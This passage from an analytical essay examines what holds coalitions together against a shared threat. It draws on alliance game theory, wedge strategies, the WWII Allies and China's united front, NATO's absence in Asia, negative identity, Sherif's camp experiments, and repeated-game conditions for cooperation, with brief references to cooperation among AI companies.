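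This also affects the choice of partner. Suppose two players each have 30 percent of the resources and the third has 40 percent. Niou and Zeigler calculate that a weak player is better off joining the other weak player with v at one half than joining the strong one with v at one quarter. It would join the strong one only if that alliance were very safe and the alternative almost certain to collapse. They conclude that states should bandwagon with friends but balance with enemies.

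Niou and Zeigler say that rivalry can leave the allies considerably better off, because a greater chance of winning can outweigh the extra cost of arming. With three equal players, however, the gain under their payoff formula peaks at only about 1 percent, when v is about one quarter, and disappears when v is one half. The increase in effort is therefore much more substantial than the increase in welfare.

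In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, allies get only shared protection from their armies. In Niou and Zeigler's model, allies can also use their armies against each other, and they earn a larger share of the spoils by contributing more. Large members make up for what small ones don't contribute when most of the benefit is shared, but small members may have to put in more effort than large ones when much of it is private.

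Several other assumptions make the second model favourable to rivals. It assumes that both allies know v and that their arming does not make a collapse more likely. It also assumes that every soldier counts fully against the enemy while remaining available against the partner, and that neither ally joins the enemy if the alliance collapses. In practice, a partner's growing army may itself cause alarm, and troops guarding a border with an ally cannot fight the enemy elsewhere.

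Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania raised their defence budgets as they became less sure of American and NATO support. Niou and Zeigler suggest that their result helps explain this, but the example fits Snyder better, because these countries fear a Russian attack without American help, whereas v measures the danger that allies will fight each other.

### How an enemy splits a coalition

Neither of these models lets the enemy bargain with one ally at the other's expense, but real enemies often try to. A wedge strategy is an attempt to break up a hostile coalition or prevent it from forming. Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argues that the wedge strategies most likely to matter use selective accommodation, which means offering one potential opponent concessions or other inducements to leave the others or stay neutral.

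Distrust between allies lets an enemy win one of them over with a smaller offer. In De Jaegher and Hoyer's stag hunt, each member gets 4 if both defend, so a member that is sure of its partner would need an offer worth more than 4 to switch sides. If it thinks its partner is only 80 percent likely to fight, defending is worth 2 on average, and an offer worth 3 is enough. The member must also believe that the enemy will keep its word, and persuading it of that is often harder than making a large enough offer.

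Germany made a successful offer of this kind in August 1939. Britain and France were trying to bring the Soviet Union into a coalition against Hitler, but they had promised to defend Poland and so could not offer Stalin Polish territory, as Hitler could. Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland and much of the rest of Eastern Europe between them in the secret part of their pact. Crawford's chapter *Germany Divides the USSR from Britain and France, 1939* gives two reasons why Hitler wanted Soviet neutrality: it would weaken a British and French blockade, and the shock might make the two countries abandon Poland. Britain and France still declared war within days after Hitler invaded Poland, but the coalition he feared did not form until he attacked the Soviet Union.

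*The Power to Divide* (Crawford, 2022) examines eight cases of diplomacy around the two world wars and concludes that states trying to divide an enemy coalition do best when they credibly accommodate the enemy's allies or likely allies. At a seminar reported in *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022), Crawford advised such states to ask whether they can outbid their opponent on what the target wants most, and whether they can deliver the reward by themselves and reasonably soon, both of which Hitler could do in 1939.

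Most recent attempts to divide allies have been less successful. Analysts at CNA, an American defence research organisation, studied six cases in which China or Russia tried to pull a country away from the United States. According to Lee, the only clear success was Russia's use of arms sales to divide Turkey from its NATO allies. Threats sometimes backfired, as when Chinese pressure pushed Australia closer to Washington. Rewards generally worked better than threats, though six cases are too few to say by how much.

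Izumikawa, another scholar of wedge strategies, objects that many historical cases contradict Crawford's preference for rewards. Izumikawa agrees that dividers usually prefer rewards, but argues that they may turn to coercion when a target's ties to their enemy seem gravely threatening. Both may be right if rewards work better on average, but states with no attractive reward to offer, or no time to wait for one to work, try threats anyway.

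A coalition's own rules can make it easier to split. NATO acts by unanimity. Crawford pointed out at the seminar that an opponent can therefore gain a great deal by winning over a single member, even a very weak one. Majority voting would remove this weakness, but it would increase the risk of entrapment, because the majority could commit a member to an action it opposed.

### Preparing for the time after victory

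Members also distrust each other because they expect to be rivals again once the enemy is beaten. In the 1980s Saudi Arabia and its smaller neighbours financed Saddam Hussein's war against Iran, which they feared more than Iraq. They also formed the Gulf Cooperation Council and moved closer to the United States in case Saddam later turned on them, as he did when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Niou and Zeigler use the case to show how states can support a dangerous partner while preparing for it to become an enemy.

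Preparing for the post-war settlement can either help or harm the common effort. Niou and Zeigler assume that members share the spoils in proportion to their contributions, so a member that wants a good position after the war fights harder. They cite the division of Europe after 1945. But if the settlement depends on who has the most troops left, each member will want its partners to do the fighting. A member may do either, depending on whether it expects to gain more by capturing territory or by preserving its strength.

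Promises do little to calm these fears. Niou and Zeigler describe an experiment by Ke, Konrad and Morath in which allies could make non-binding announcements that they did not intend to attack each other. These announcements did not make conflict between the allies less likely.

In *Dangerous alliances*, a study of alliances before and during the First World War, Patricia Weitsman found that states frequently ally to keep the peace among themselves, and not only to face an outside threat. An alliance may look united to outsiders while its members face serious threats from one another. Its cohesion in war therefore depends partly on how much the members feared each other beforehand.

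Weitsman's *Alliance Cohesion and Coalition Warfare* examines wartime cohesion on both sides of the First World War. Italy's conduct shows why cohesion was difficult. Italy had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but it also wanted Austrian territory, and the alliance had served partly to keep Italy and Austria-Hungary from fighting each other. Italy stayed neutral in 1914. In 1915 Britain, France and Russia secretly promised it the land it wanted, and it joined the war on their side. Austria-Hungary could have matched the offer only by giving up its own territory, and it was slow to offer much.

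### The Allies, 1941 to 1945

When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Britain gained an ally that had been helping to supply Germany. Churchill, a lifelong opponent of communism, joked that he would at least speak favourably of the Devil if Hitler invaded hell. Within three weeks, Britain and the Soviet Union had promised to help each other and not to make a separate peace with Germany.

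Fear of abandonment dominated relations between the Soviet Union and its Western allies from the start. In July 1941 Stalin asked for a second front, a British landing in Western Europe that would draw German troops away from the Soviet Union. In 1942 Roosevelt encouraged Soviet hopes of a landing that year, but the Americans and British invaded North Africa instead. They invaded Sicily and mainland Italy in 1943 and did not land in Normandy until June 1944. Meanwhile the Red Army was fighting most of the German army. About 8.7 million Soviet soldiers died, compared with roughly 400,000 each from the United States and Britain. Stalin could reasonably suspect that his partners were letting Germany and the Soviet Union exhaust each other.

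The western leaders worried that Stalin might make another deal with Hitler. In January 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill announced that they would accept only unconditional surrender, partly to assure Stalin that they would not bargain with Germany. The United States also sent the Soviet Union about $11 billion in trucks, food, aircraft and other supplies. The aid did not make up for the Soviet Union's higher casualties, but it was a costly, visible contribution that directly helped the Red Army.

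Germany tried to exploit the distrust. In April 1943 it announced that it had found the graves of thousands of Polish officers at Katyn. Soviet police had murdered them in 1940, but Stalin denied responsibility and broke off relations with the Polish government in exile in London. Churchill suspected that the Germans were telling the truth, but he kept the coalition together by not publicly accusing the Soviet Union.

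At Tehran in late 1943, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed that a Soviet offensive would accompany the Normandy landings. It began about two weeks after the landings. The three leaders were also preparing for the peace. In October 1944 Churchill and Stalin privately agreed on shares of influence in the Balkans, including 90 percent for the Soviet Union in Romania and 90 percent for Britain in Greece. The percentages had no precise meaning, but the agreement reduced the risk that the two powers would clash in either country.

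The last months of the war were more tense. In March 1945 American intelligence officers met an SS general in Switzerland to discuss a German surrender in Italy. The Soviet government, which had no one at the talks, accused its allies of negotiating behind its back, and Roosevelt replied angrily. In April Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, offered to surrender to the western Allies alone. Churchill and President Truman refused and informed Stalin. Despite their hostility, the allies had stayed in the war, carried out their most important joint decisions and rejected a separate peace.

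This was partly because Germany never made an attractive offer in time. Hitler had broken his pact with Stalin and was fighting to destroy the Soviet state, and he rejected Japanese suggestions that he make peace in the east. Historians still disagree about how serious the rumoured German-Soviet contacts in Stockholm in 1943 were. The coalition's record of resisting side deals is impressive, but Hitler tested it less skilfully than he had tested Britain and France in 1939.

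### The Second United Front in China

China's Nationalist government, under Chiang Kai-shek, had been fighting the Communists since 1927. In December 1936, two of Chiang's generals kidnapped him in Xi'an to make him stop the civil war and resist Japan. After Japan launched a full invasion in July 1937, the two parties formed the Second United Front. The Communists nominally put their troops under Chiang's command, as the Eighth Route Army and the New Fourth Army, but kept control of them.

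Cooperation was best in the first year or so, while Japan was advancing rapidly. After Wuhan fell in October 1938, the front largely stabilised. The Communists spread through the countryside behind Japanese lines, where they recruited soldiers, collected taxes and set up local governments. By their own figures, their forces grew from about 92,000 in 1937 to about 500,000 in 1940. Chiang could see that an organisation he had nearly destroyed was becoming a rival state. His government blockaded the main Communist base in the northwest, and the two parties' troops began fighting over territory.

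In late 1940 Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government ordered the Communist New Fourth Army to move north of the Yangtze. The army's headquarters and about 9,000 troops began to leave their base in southern Anhui in early January 1941, after delays and by a southern route. A much larger Nationalist force surrounded them and destroyed most of the column within about a week. Chiang then disbanded the New Fourth Army, and the Communists rebuilt it under new commanders. The Nationalists called the attack a punishment for disobedience, while the Communists called it an ambush of troops who were obeying the order.

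The front survived in name, but joint command had effectively ended. The government stopped supplying Communist forces and continued to keep large numbers of troops around the Communist base. Both parties kept fighting Japan separately, and neither Chiang nor Mao Zedong, the Communist leader, made peace with it. Foreign governments also discouraged a complete break. The Soviet Union was supplying Chiang's government and wanted China to keep Japan busy, and American officials warned against civil war.

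Japan won over one important Nationalist, Wang Jingwei, a former prime minister and rival of Chiang Kai-shek. Wang left the wartime capital in December 1938 and set up a government in Nanjing under Japanese protection in 1940. His defection showed Chiang's commanders that a side deal was possible, but Japan offered Wang so little independence that few leading figures followed him.

Niou and Zeigler mention the alliance between Mao and Chiang as an example of how cooperating with an adversary can be beneficial. Their model partly fits this case, since the weaker party did fear its partner and built up its forces quickly. However, much of this added strength put no more pressure on Japan, because each side needed troops to guard against the other or to control territory that both wanted. The model assumes that the same forces can both fight the common enemy and guard against the partner, which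 was not true in China.

### What differed between the two coalitions

The severity of the threat does not explain why Roosevelt and Stalin's coalition held and Chiang and Mao's did not. By January 1941 Japan had taken China's capital, most of its largest cities and much of its coast. Germany never landed an army in Britain and had no means of invading the United States. If severity were decisive, Chiang and Mao should have cooperated at least as well.

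Geography is a better explanation. For most of the war, the Soviet Union fought in the east while the Americans and British fought elsewhere, so a Soviet victory in Ukraine took no territory from Britain. In China, the Nationalists and Communists competed for the same villages, and each new Communist base reduced the area Chiang could hope to govern. The Allies' quarrels fit this explanation because they worsened in 1944 and 1945 as the armies approached each other and the Allied governments had to decide who would govern the countries between them.

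Churchill and Stalin could divide what they were competing for, with each accepting the other's influence in a different country. Chiang and Mao each meant to govern all of China, so dividing the provinces would not have satisfied both for long. Roosevelt and Churchill also never claimed the right to command Stalin's troops, but Chiang claimed authority over the Communist armies, so a disagreement about where those armies should fight became a dispute about whether they had to obey him.

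A third difference was how much the members needed each other. The western Allies could not easily have defeated Germany without the Red Army, and Soviet commanders relied on American trucks and food. Once the Chinese front had stabilised, each Chinese party could expect to survive without the other's help. But a weakening enemy does not always lead to a split, since the Allies stayed together for almost two years after the middle of 1943, while Germany was mostly retreating.

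Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered, especially since one coalition consisted of states and the other of parties to an unfinished civil war. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that a grave threat does not guarantee cohesion. Nor does such a threat always stop rivals from joining the enemy. It stopped Chiang and Mao in 1941, but not Wang Jingwei.

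## Shared identity and identity built on an opponent

Besides seeking their own safety or profit, members of a coalition can come to treat a partner's losses as partly their own, which would make free riding and side deals less tempting. A coalition has a collective identity when its members feel that they are one "we", so that harm to one counts as harm to all.

### How members come to care about each other

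Wendt (1994), in *Collective Identity Formation and the International State*, argued that governments that start cooperating for selfish reasons may begin to see themselves as partners and then want different things. As a constructivist, he thinks that states' identities and interests arise partly from their dealings with each other. He objected that economists and many political scientists take states' selfishness for granted when they ask how to make them cooperate. He treated identification as a matter of degree, ranging from seeing another state as an enemy to seeing its welfare as part of one's own.

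Wendt thought states could move towards a collective identity if they came to depend more on each other, if their domestic institutions became more alike, or if their leaders acted as partners until the role became a habit. A common opponent could have the same effect, and he allowed that the opponent might be an abstract danger such as nuclear war or ecological collapse. He proposed this as a theory and did not test how often states have formed such an identity.

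Even a little concern for a partner can change what a member should do. In De Jaegher and Hoyer's defence game, the resource is worth 10 to each member and protection costs 6. Assume now that A values each unit its partner receives at a fraction, w, of a unit of its own. If B defends against a storm, defending is worth 4 + 4w to A, while free riding is worth 5 − w, because B ends up losing 1. Defending is therefore better if w is more than 0.2. The threshold is the same if B does nothing, so a member that cares about its partner more than one-fifth as much as about itself will defend whatever it expects the partner to do. In the original game, where w is 0, free riding is better even for a member that is certain its partner will defend.

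A's concern for B lowers the trust A needs to defend against an attacker who picks the target, from C/V to C/(V(1 + w)). If w is 0.2, A should defend when it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to defend, instead of more than 60 percent. Concern also means the enemy must offer A more in a side deal. If A is sure B will defend and w is 0.2, the offer must be more than 6 instead of more than 4, because A also minds that its desertion takes B from 4 to −6.

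Nobody has a reliable measure of w for a government or a company, but individuals form a sense of "we" easily. In a 1971 experiment, Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol which of two abstract painters they preferred, and the boys then gave more money to anonymous boys who supposedly shared their taste. People in such experiments tend to maximize the total when they divide money within their group, but try to increase their group's advantage when they divide it between their group and outsiders.

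Coalitions of states or companies start at a disadvantage in building a shared identity, because citizens and employees already think of their own country or company as "we". An engineer who identifies strongly with one AI company may see its rivals as outsiders, even if the companies have promised to work together.

### Why NATO had no counterpart in Asia

After the Second World War, the United States joined a single alliance with most of Western Europe but relied mainly on separate treaties with its Asian partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines. Under the NATO treaty, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), founded in 1954, had eight members, but its treaty described an attack on a member only as a threat to peace and safety. SEATO also had no unified command. American officials tried to avoid the acronym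 because it invited comparison with NATO.

Hemmer and Katzenstein argue in *Why is There No NATO in Asia?* (2002) that identity helps explain why the United States built a multilateral alliance in Europe but not in Asia. Joint decision-making gives an alliance's weaker members some influence over the strongest. American officials trusted Europeans with this influence because they saw them as part of the same civilisation, but they saw Asians as alien and inferior. One State Department memo warned that purely Western action in Asia would suggest that Americans looked down on Asians, "because that is indeed our attitude". Dean Acheson visited Europe at least eleven times as secretary of state but never went to East Asia. His colleague Robert Lovett said that a common Western outlook, rather than the Soviet threat, was the "cement" of the NATO treaty.

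Other explanations do not fully explain why the United States formed a joint alliance in Europe but not in Asia. Asian governments' fear of Japan is not enough, because Europeans had at least as much reason to fear Germany and Washington still pressed them to work with it. The main danger in Asia came from communist insurgents, which might have called for separate arrangements in each country. But the United States mostly feared subversion in Western Europe too when it worked with countries there jointly under the Marshall Plan, its post-war aid programme. The Korean War, which began in 1950, led to a military build-up in NATO but not to a joint alliance in Asia.

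Realists, who explain alliances by power and security, reply that the Europeans had more to offer. Hemmer and Katzenstein accept part of this, but point out that in the late 1940s the United States was far stronger than its allies in either region. They suggest that American officials expected Europe to recover partly because they identified with it. That may be true, but Europe's industry and skilled workers also made recovery a reasonable forecast, and Europe did recover.

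Victor Cha's *Powerplay* (2010) offers another strategic explanation, based on the fear of entrapment. Chiang Kai-shek, by then in Taiwan, wanted to reconquer mainland China, and South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, wanted to unify Korea by force. Washington could restrain each of them more easily through a separate treaty. *‘We need allies and collective security’* extends this reasoning to allies who do not want a war but fear an attack. If they commit themselves to collective security, they send the United States a costly signal that they are determined to defend the status quo. Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had promised to defend each other in March 1948, a year before they joined NATO.

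Acharya (2005), in *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?*, objects that most explanations focus too much on the United States, and argues that a norm against collective defence had developed in Asia. Hemmer and Katzenstein say that many prospective members wanted an alliance like NATO. Disagreement among Asian governments may explain part of this contradiction. Chiang and Rhee wanted a Pacific pact, while India and Indonesia wanted to stay out of the Cold War blocs.

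Latin America is a harder case for the identity argument. In 1947 the United States and most Latin American states signed the Rio Treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Yet Hemmer and Katzenstein themselves cite research showing that American leaders had long ranked Latin Americans below Europeans. If so, the United States did not need a strong sense of shared identity to join a multilateral pact.

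Hemmer and Katzenstein treat identity as only part of the explanation, and they call the evidence about its origins "relatively sketchy". NATO's founders included Portugal, a dictatorship, and Italy, which has no Atlantic coast, because both were strategically useful. American officials hardly ever spoke of a North Atlantic region before March 1948, although the community was supposedly ancient. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, promoted the idea because he expected Americans to accept a "North Atlantic" alliance more readily than a "European" one.

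Leaders can therefore promote an identity to support an alliance they already want, which makes it hard to tell whether the identity caused the alliance. *European integration, Asian subordination* (Hatch, 2022) explains the difference between Europe and Asia by both identity and power, which seems the most reasonable reading. Identity probably affected whom American officials trusted to share control, but there is little reason to think it would have produced NATO without the military reasons. An alliance can also last without a strong shared identity, since the American treaties with Japan and South Korea are still in force.

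### Groups defined by what they are not

A group has a negative identity when its members define it by what it is not or by whom they oppose. Anti-fascists, for example, can include liberals, communists and monarchists who agree on almost nothing else. Sun, IBM, Oracle and other companies backed the programming language Java against Microsoft in the 1990s, even though they competed with each other and had different products and plans.

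The psychologist Erik Erikson used the term "negative identity" differently. In his work on adolescence, a young person forms a negative identity by adopting a role that parents and teachers have warned against, such as that of the delinquent. As the term is used here, a coalition with a negative identity may be entirely respectable, and its members reject their opponent's role instead of adopting it.

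In *Negational categorization and intergroup behavior* (2008), Zhong, Phillips and colleagues studied individuals who define themselves by what they are not, as when a psychologist thinks "I am not an economist" rather than "I am a psychologist". In one of their four studies, people who felt a need to be distinctive thought more readily of what they were not. In the other three, people who defined themselves by what they were not disparaged outsiders more than people who defined themselves by what they were.

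The effect seems to arise at least partly because defining a group by what it is not draws attention to how it differs from outsiders. *Negational categorization and intergroup behavior* found that people were less hostile when the experimenters also emphasised their connections to similar people. This is direct evidence that a negative identity can increase hostility, but it concerns individuals' attitudes. The studies did not test whether people with such an identity make more sacrifices for each other or refuse separate deals.

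Zhong and his colleague Adam Galinsky also argued that negative identities help to build coalitions. *Negational identity powerful political tool* (2008), a press report on their research during that year's American presidential campaign, quotes them saying that people who cannot agree on who they are "often agree on who or what they are not". Reminding people of this could shift their loyalties and political preferences. But changing someone's preference between candidates is much easier than persuading a company to give up revenue for a competitor.

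Politicians were uniting against shared opponents long before psychologists studied the practice. *The Sociology of Conflict*, an essay by the German sociologist Georg Simmel, describes how radical Whigs in eighteenth-century Britain joined the Tories against Robert Walpole, the Whig prime minister. The radicals disliked Walpole because they thought his government was not Whig enough, so their strong opposition to Tory beliefs was what led them to work with the Tories.

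In the defence game, hostility to the attacker can have the same effect as concern for a partner. Suppose A cares nothing for B but gets an extra 2 units of satisfaction whenever the attacker fails. The trust A needs then falls from 60 percent (6/10) to 50 percent (6/12), and the amount a side deal must offer A rises to more than 6. Both figures are the same as when A cares about B one-fifth as much as about itself. While the attacker is active, an observer could not tell from A's conduct which motive it has.

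When the attacker is gone or the danger is a storm, A has no one to thwart, so hostility gives A no reason to protect B, but concern for B still does. A coalition that has cooperated loyally against an enemy may therefore be badly prepared for a danger with no enemy behind it.

### Whether outside conflict unites a group

The idea that outside conflict makes a group more united long predates the psychological experiments. Simmel reasoned that a group in a fight has to concentrate its efforts, as an individual does. Members who dislike each other can keep their distance in peacetime, but in a conflict they have to work closely together, so they must either tolerate each other or part. He wrote that a crisis may leave a family with hidden differences united for a long time or permanently divided.

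Simmel also considered separate actors who have little in common except an enemy. He thought that most coalitions between existing groups are defensive, because even very different members can share the goal of self-preservation. De Dreu and Gross (2018), in *Revisiting the form and function of conflict*, similarly propose that people defending their group develop a sense of belonging spontaneously, while attackers need institutions to motivate and coordinate them. This would fit Duffield's data, in which offensive alliances were short-lived.

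Simmel thought that a standing threat binds a coalition with a shared opponent better than open fighting does. His example is the Achaean League, an alliance of Greek cities in the third century BC that was surrounded by enemies who were all busy elsewhere. He argued that people react less personally to a distant danger, so more of them can react in the same way. The explanation is ingenious, but a single ancient league does little to test it.

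The American sociologist Lewis Coser turned Simmel's essay into a set of propositions. Coser (1956), in *The Functions of Social Conflict*, agreed that conflict with outsiders can create coalitions among people who were previously strangers or even enemies. The book grew out of a doctoral dissertation for which Coser had first planned to cover all of Simmel's work. He set two conditions for conflict to make an existing group more cohesive:

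- Members must already have enough solidarity to think the group worth preserving.
- They must see the danger as facing the whole group, and not only some of its members.

If either condition fails, the conflict may break the group up. The Chinese united front of 1937 met the second condition better than the first. Both parties knew that Japan threatened all of China, but neither thought their partnership worth preserving for its own sake. The wartime Allies did not fully meet the second condition in the Pacific, where the Soviet Union stayed out of the fighting for most of the war.

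Prior solidarity is a sensible condition, but it is hard to test. An analyst who concludes that a group lacked solidarity just because it later broke up is reasoning in a circle, which can also happen with Walt's theory of threats. Better evidence would come from before the conflict, such as members helping each other when doing so required a sacrifice.

Stein (1976) reviewed research in sociology, anthropology, psychology and political science in *Conflict and Cohesion*, and found that outside conflict increases a group's cohesion only under certain conditions. These included both of Coser's conditions. The group also had to be able to deal with the threat by working together, and its leaders needed enough authority to enforce unity, especially if some members did not feel threatened. Stein considered the studies "hardly adequate", so they are better evidence that outside conflict does not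 always increase cohesion than they are for these exact conditions.

A coalition of companies or states will often struggle to meet the requirement about leaders. A government can tax or imprison citizens who refuse to help in a war, but the head of one AI company cannot do this to a competitor, and no state has such authority over both the United States and China.

*The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011), a review, reports that conflict between groups affects the emotional bonds within them, encourages self-sacrifice and promotes stereotypes of insiders and outsiders. Greater unity can therefore come with a less accurate picture of the opponent. In *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict*, Rempel and Fisher (1997) found that groups whose sense of threat rose sharply became worse at solving problems, whether their cohesion had risen or stayed the same.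 Groups with high and rising cohesion also did worse, however much the threat had grown. Rempel and Fisher connect this with groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to stop questioning their decisions. A coalition facing a difficult technical danger could therefore become more united but less able to deal with it.

### Sherif's summer camps

The best-known experiments on common enemies and common tasks took place at American summer camps. In 1949 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought 24 boys of about twelve to a camp in Connecticut. After a few days they split the boys into two groups, deliberately separating many friends. They made the groups compete, and the groups became hostile to each other. To reduce the hostility, the staff formed a softball team from both groups to play boys from outside the camp.

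Sherif reported that this common enemy brought the boys together for a time. But he did not recommend the method, because it makes peace between two groups by starting a conflict with a third. It is also hard to draw a firm conclusion from the result, because the study had only one pair of groups, the opponent was a softball team, and no comparable pair went without the game.

Sherif's team tried a different remedy in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They divided 22 boys, most of them eleven years old, into the Rattlers and the Eagles, kept the groups apart for about a week, and then had them compete in a tournament for prizes. The groups insulted each other, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals and films did not reduce the hostility, and the boys threw food at each other during some of the meals.

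The staff then arranged problems that neither group could easily solve alone. The boys had to find out why the camp's water had stopped, pool their money to hire a film, and pull a truck that supposedly would not start. Hostility declined over several days. The share of the Rattlers' friendship choices that went to Eagles rose from 6.4 percent at the end of the tournament to 36.4 percent after the shared tasks. Among the Eagles, the share that went to Rattlers rose from 7.5 to 23.2 percent.

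Robbers Cave is encouraging for coalitions that face a danger without an enemy, but the evidence is weak. The study had only one pair of groups, so it can't rule out that the boys became friendlier because time passed or the tournament ended. The tasks also hinted at an opponent, because the staff suggested that vandals might have damaged the water supply. The stuck truck was an unusually favourable problem because everyone could see it, had to pull at the same moment, and knew at once whether the effort had worked.

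At another camp, in New York State in 1953, Sherif's team again let the boys make friends before dividing them, but this time the boys did not turn on each other. They began to suspect that the staff were responsible for the thefts and damage meant to provoke them, and Sherif ended the experiment early. Gina Perry reconstructed these events from archives and interviews in *The Lost Boys* (2018), and also criticised how heavily the adults had steered the boys at Robbers Cave.

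The failed camp suggests that friendships made before a conflict can survive attempts to divide a group, which is roughly what Coser's first condition predicts. But the boys in Connecticut had also made friends before the split, yet they fought. The camps are best seen as demonstrations of what can happen, not as evidence of how often it does.

### Cooperation after war

Studies of war have larger samples and involve a much more serious threat. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) brings together nearly 20 studies that used surveys and behavioural experiments from more than 40 countries. People who had experienced more wartime violence tended to take part more in community groups and local affairs, and to behave more generously in experiments, than people who had experienced less.

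Violence does not strike at random, so people who experienced it may have differed beforehand from those who did not. Armed groups might attack villages that were already well organised, or the least cooperative people might flee. Bauer and colleagues considered such explanations and did not think they accounted for the whole pattern. The pattern also appeared in many countries, so a single local accident is unlikely to explain it.

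War may mainly strengthen cooperation within a person's own group. Bauer and colleagues found some signs of this, though they were less sure of it than of the general increase in cooperation. An earlier study by Bauer and other colleagues (2014) tested more than 1,000 children and adults affected by wars in Georgia and Sierra Leone. People with greater exposure to war were more willing to share equally with members of their own group, but not with outsiders. The change appeared mainly in those who had lived through the war between the ages of about seven and twenty.

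Violence between neighbours can have the opposite effect. For *Legacies of Violence* (2013), Cassar, Grosjean and Whitt ran experiments and surveys in Tajikistan about a decade after its civil war. People who had suffered violence trusted others in their own communities less, especially where the opposing sides had lived close together. This resembles the Chinese case, where the coalition's members were competing for the same villages.

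A coalition's cohesion depends greatly on which group its members regard as their own. If a shared danger makes Americans more loyal to the United States and Chinese people more loyal to China, each country will become more cohesive, but cooperation between them will get no easier. The same could happen to rival companies if a crisis makes employees rally around their own employer. The studies of war mostly concern villages, ethnic groups and citizens of one country, so they give little reason to expect that a danger alone will create a shared identity among states.

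### How brittle a negative identity is

The main attraction of an identity built on an opponent is that it requires little agreement on aims. The Whigs and Tories who opposed Walpole did not need a common programme, and Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin could fight Germany without agreeing on democracy or property. History has many similar cases, so there is good evidence that such coalitions are possible. It is less clear that opposition alone keeps them together, since the Allies also depended on each other's armies and supplies.

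Critics argue that such a coalition needs a continuing opponent. Simmel thought that groups often lose their unity when they run out of enemies, and gave the example of Protestants, who split into liberal and orthodox parties once their original opponent was no longer an active danger. He also gave counterexamples, including France and Spain, whose people kept the unity they had gained in war. He thought the outcome depended on whether members had other ties. Bauer and colleagues' evidence that people cooperate more after a war has ended also suggests that groups don't strictly need an enemy, but those people usually had a community to return to. NATO outlasted the Soviet Union, but it had positive values and institutions as well as an opponent. No experiment has yet compared coalitions built on a shared identity with those built on an opponent, before and after the opponent disappears, so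 the critics' claim is plausible but largely untested.

A coalition that depends on an opponent may also refuse a good settlement. Simmel noticed that persecuted religious minorities in England often rejected the government's offers of tolerance. A partial concession would have satisfied the more moderate members and weakened the rest. For the same reason, coalition leaders may resist evidence that a danger has shrunk.

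There is better evidence that leaders have reason to exaggerate the danger. In three studies reported in *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* (Barclay and Benard, 2013), people played a cooperative group game and could pay to make a threat to the group look greater than it was. Participants did so, and those in privileged positions paid more. The exaggeration made others cooperate and helped the privileged players keep their positions. Players who cooperated less exaggerated more.

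Real leaders have sometimes admitted to something similar. In 1950 American officials wrote NSC-68, a secret report that called for a large increase in military spending to counter the Soviet Union. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, later conceded in his memoirs that the report's supporters had made their case "clearer than truth". Leaders can also benefit personally from a real danger. George W. Bush's Gallup approval rating rose from 51 percent just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90 percent less than two weeks later.

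Any leader whose position or budget depends on a threat has an incentive to exaggerate it, even the head of a coalition with admirable shared values. A negative identity probably strengthens that incentive, because the coalition has nothing else to appeal to, but Barclay and Benard did not test this. Exaggeration is also risky in a coalition of independent members. Citizens may be unable to check their government's claims, but states and AI companies have their own experts, and a member that catches its partners exaggerating may doubt their next warning.

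The last charge is that such groups turn on members they suspect of disloyalty. Simmel wrote that groups at war are not tolerant, and that small ones are the least tolerant because one wavering member can endanger the whole. He thought this could even help a group, as when the more hesitant members of Britain's Whig opposition left in 1793 and those who remained could follow a more consistent policy. Coser also expected groups in continued struggle to suppress disagreement until they split or forced dissenters out. But he thought a group that silences disagreement loses a useful warning that something is wrong.

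Both sides in the early Cold War drove out some of their own members. After the Communists won in China, the anti-communist campaign associated with Senator Joseph McCarthy forced many Asia specialists out of the American foreign service, which needed them to understand the region. In 1948 the Soviet-led bloc expelled Yugoslavia for refusing to follow Moscow. Other communist countries then purged alleged Yugoslav sympathisers, and Hungary executed its former foreign minister, László Rajk, in 1949.

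These cases show that the danger is real, but not what causes it. Stalin had already purged his own party in the 1930s, and he had power over the governments of Eastern Europe that few coalition leaders have over their partners. Zhong and colleagues' experiments measured hostility to outsiders, not to suspected traitors, so they do not help identify the cause. The evidence that negative identity itself leads to purges is therefore weaker than the evidence that leaders gain from exaggerating a threat.

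Cohesion probably also depends on how much members expect of each other. Coser argued that close-knit groups, which demand a person's whole loyalty, suppress conflict until it becomes explosive, while looser groups can let members quarrel about one matter and cooperate on another. Roosevelt and Churchill wanted Stalin to keep fighting Germany and refuse a separate peace, but did not require him to share their politics. A partner that has promised only a few specific things can be disloyal only by breaking those promises, and the others can check whether it has kept them without asking what it believes.

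## What happens to a coalition when the threat fades

A member has more reason to keep its promises if it expects to need its partners again. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can punish cheating in one round by refusing to cooperate in the next. If only the threat brings the members together, they lose this punishment when the threat ends. A coalition can therefore start to fail while the threat is still present, because its members already expect it to pass.

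### The chance that the threat will last

Suppose two members each get R in a round when both cooperate and P in a round when both cheat. A member that cheats while its partner cooperates gets T, which is more than R, but only once, because the partner never cooperates with it again. Let s be the chance that the threat lasts another round. Let d measure patience, so that a payoff next round is worth d times the same payoff now.

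Cheating brings an extra T − R at once and costs R − P in every later round that the threat lasts. Cooperation can last if the expected cost is at least as large as the gain, which is true when

d × s ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If a member gets 5 by cheating while the other cooperates (T), 3 when both cooperate (R) and 1 when both cheat (P), cooperation can last only if d times s is at least 0.5. Here d is how much members value the future and s is the chance that the threat continues. With d at 0.9, s must be about 0.56 or more. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two members who each expect the other to cheat will both cheat. Less patient members need a more durable threat. If d is 0.6, s must be at least about 0.83, and if d is below 0.5, a member will cheat even when it is certain that the threat will last. A government that expects to lose the next election may be that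 impatient.

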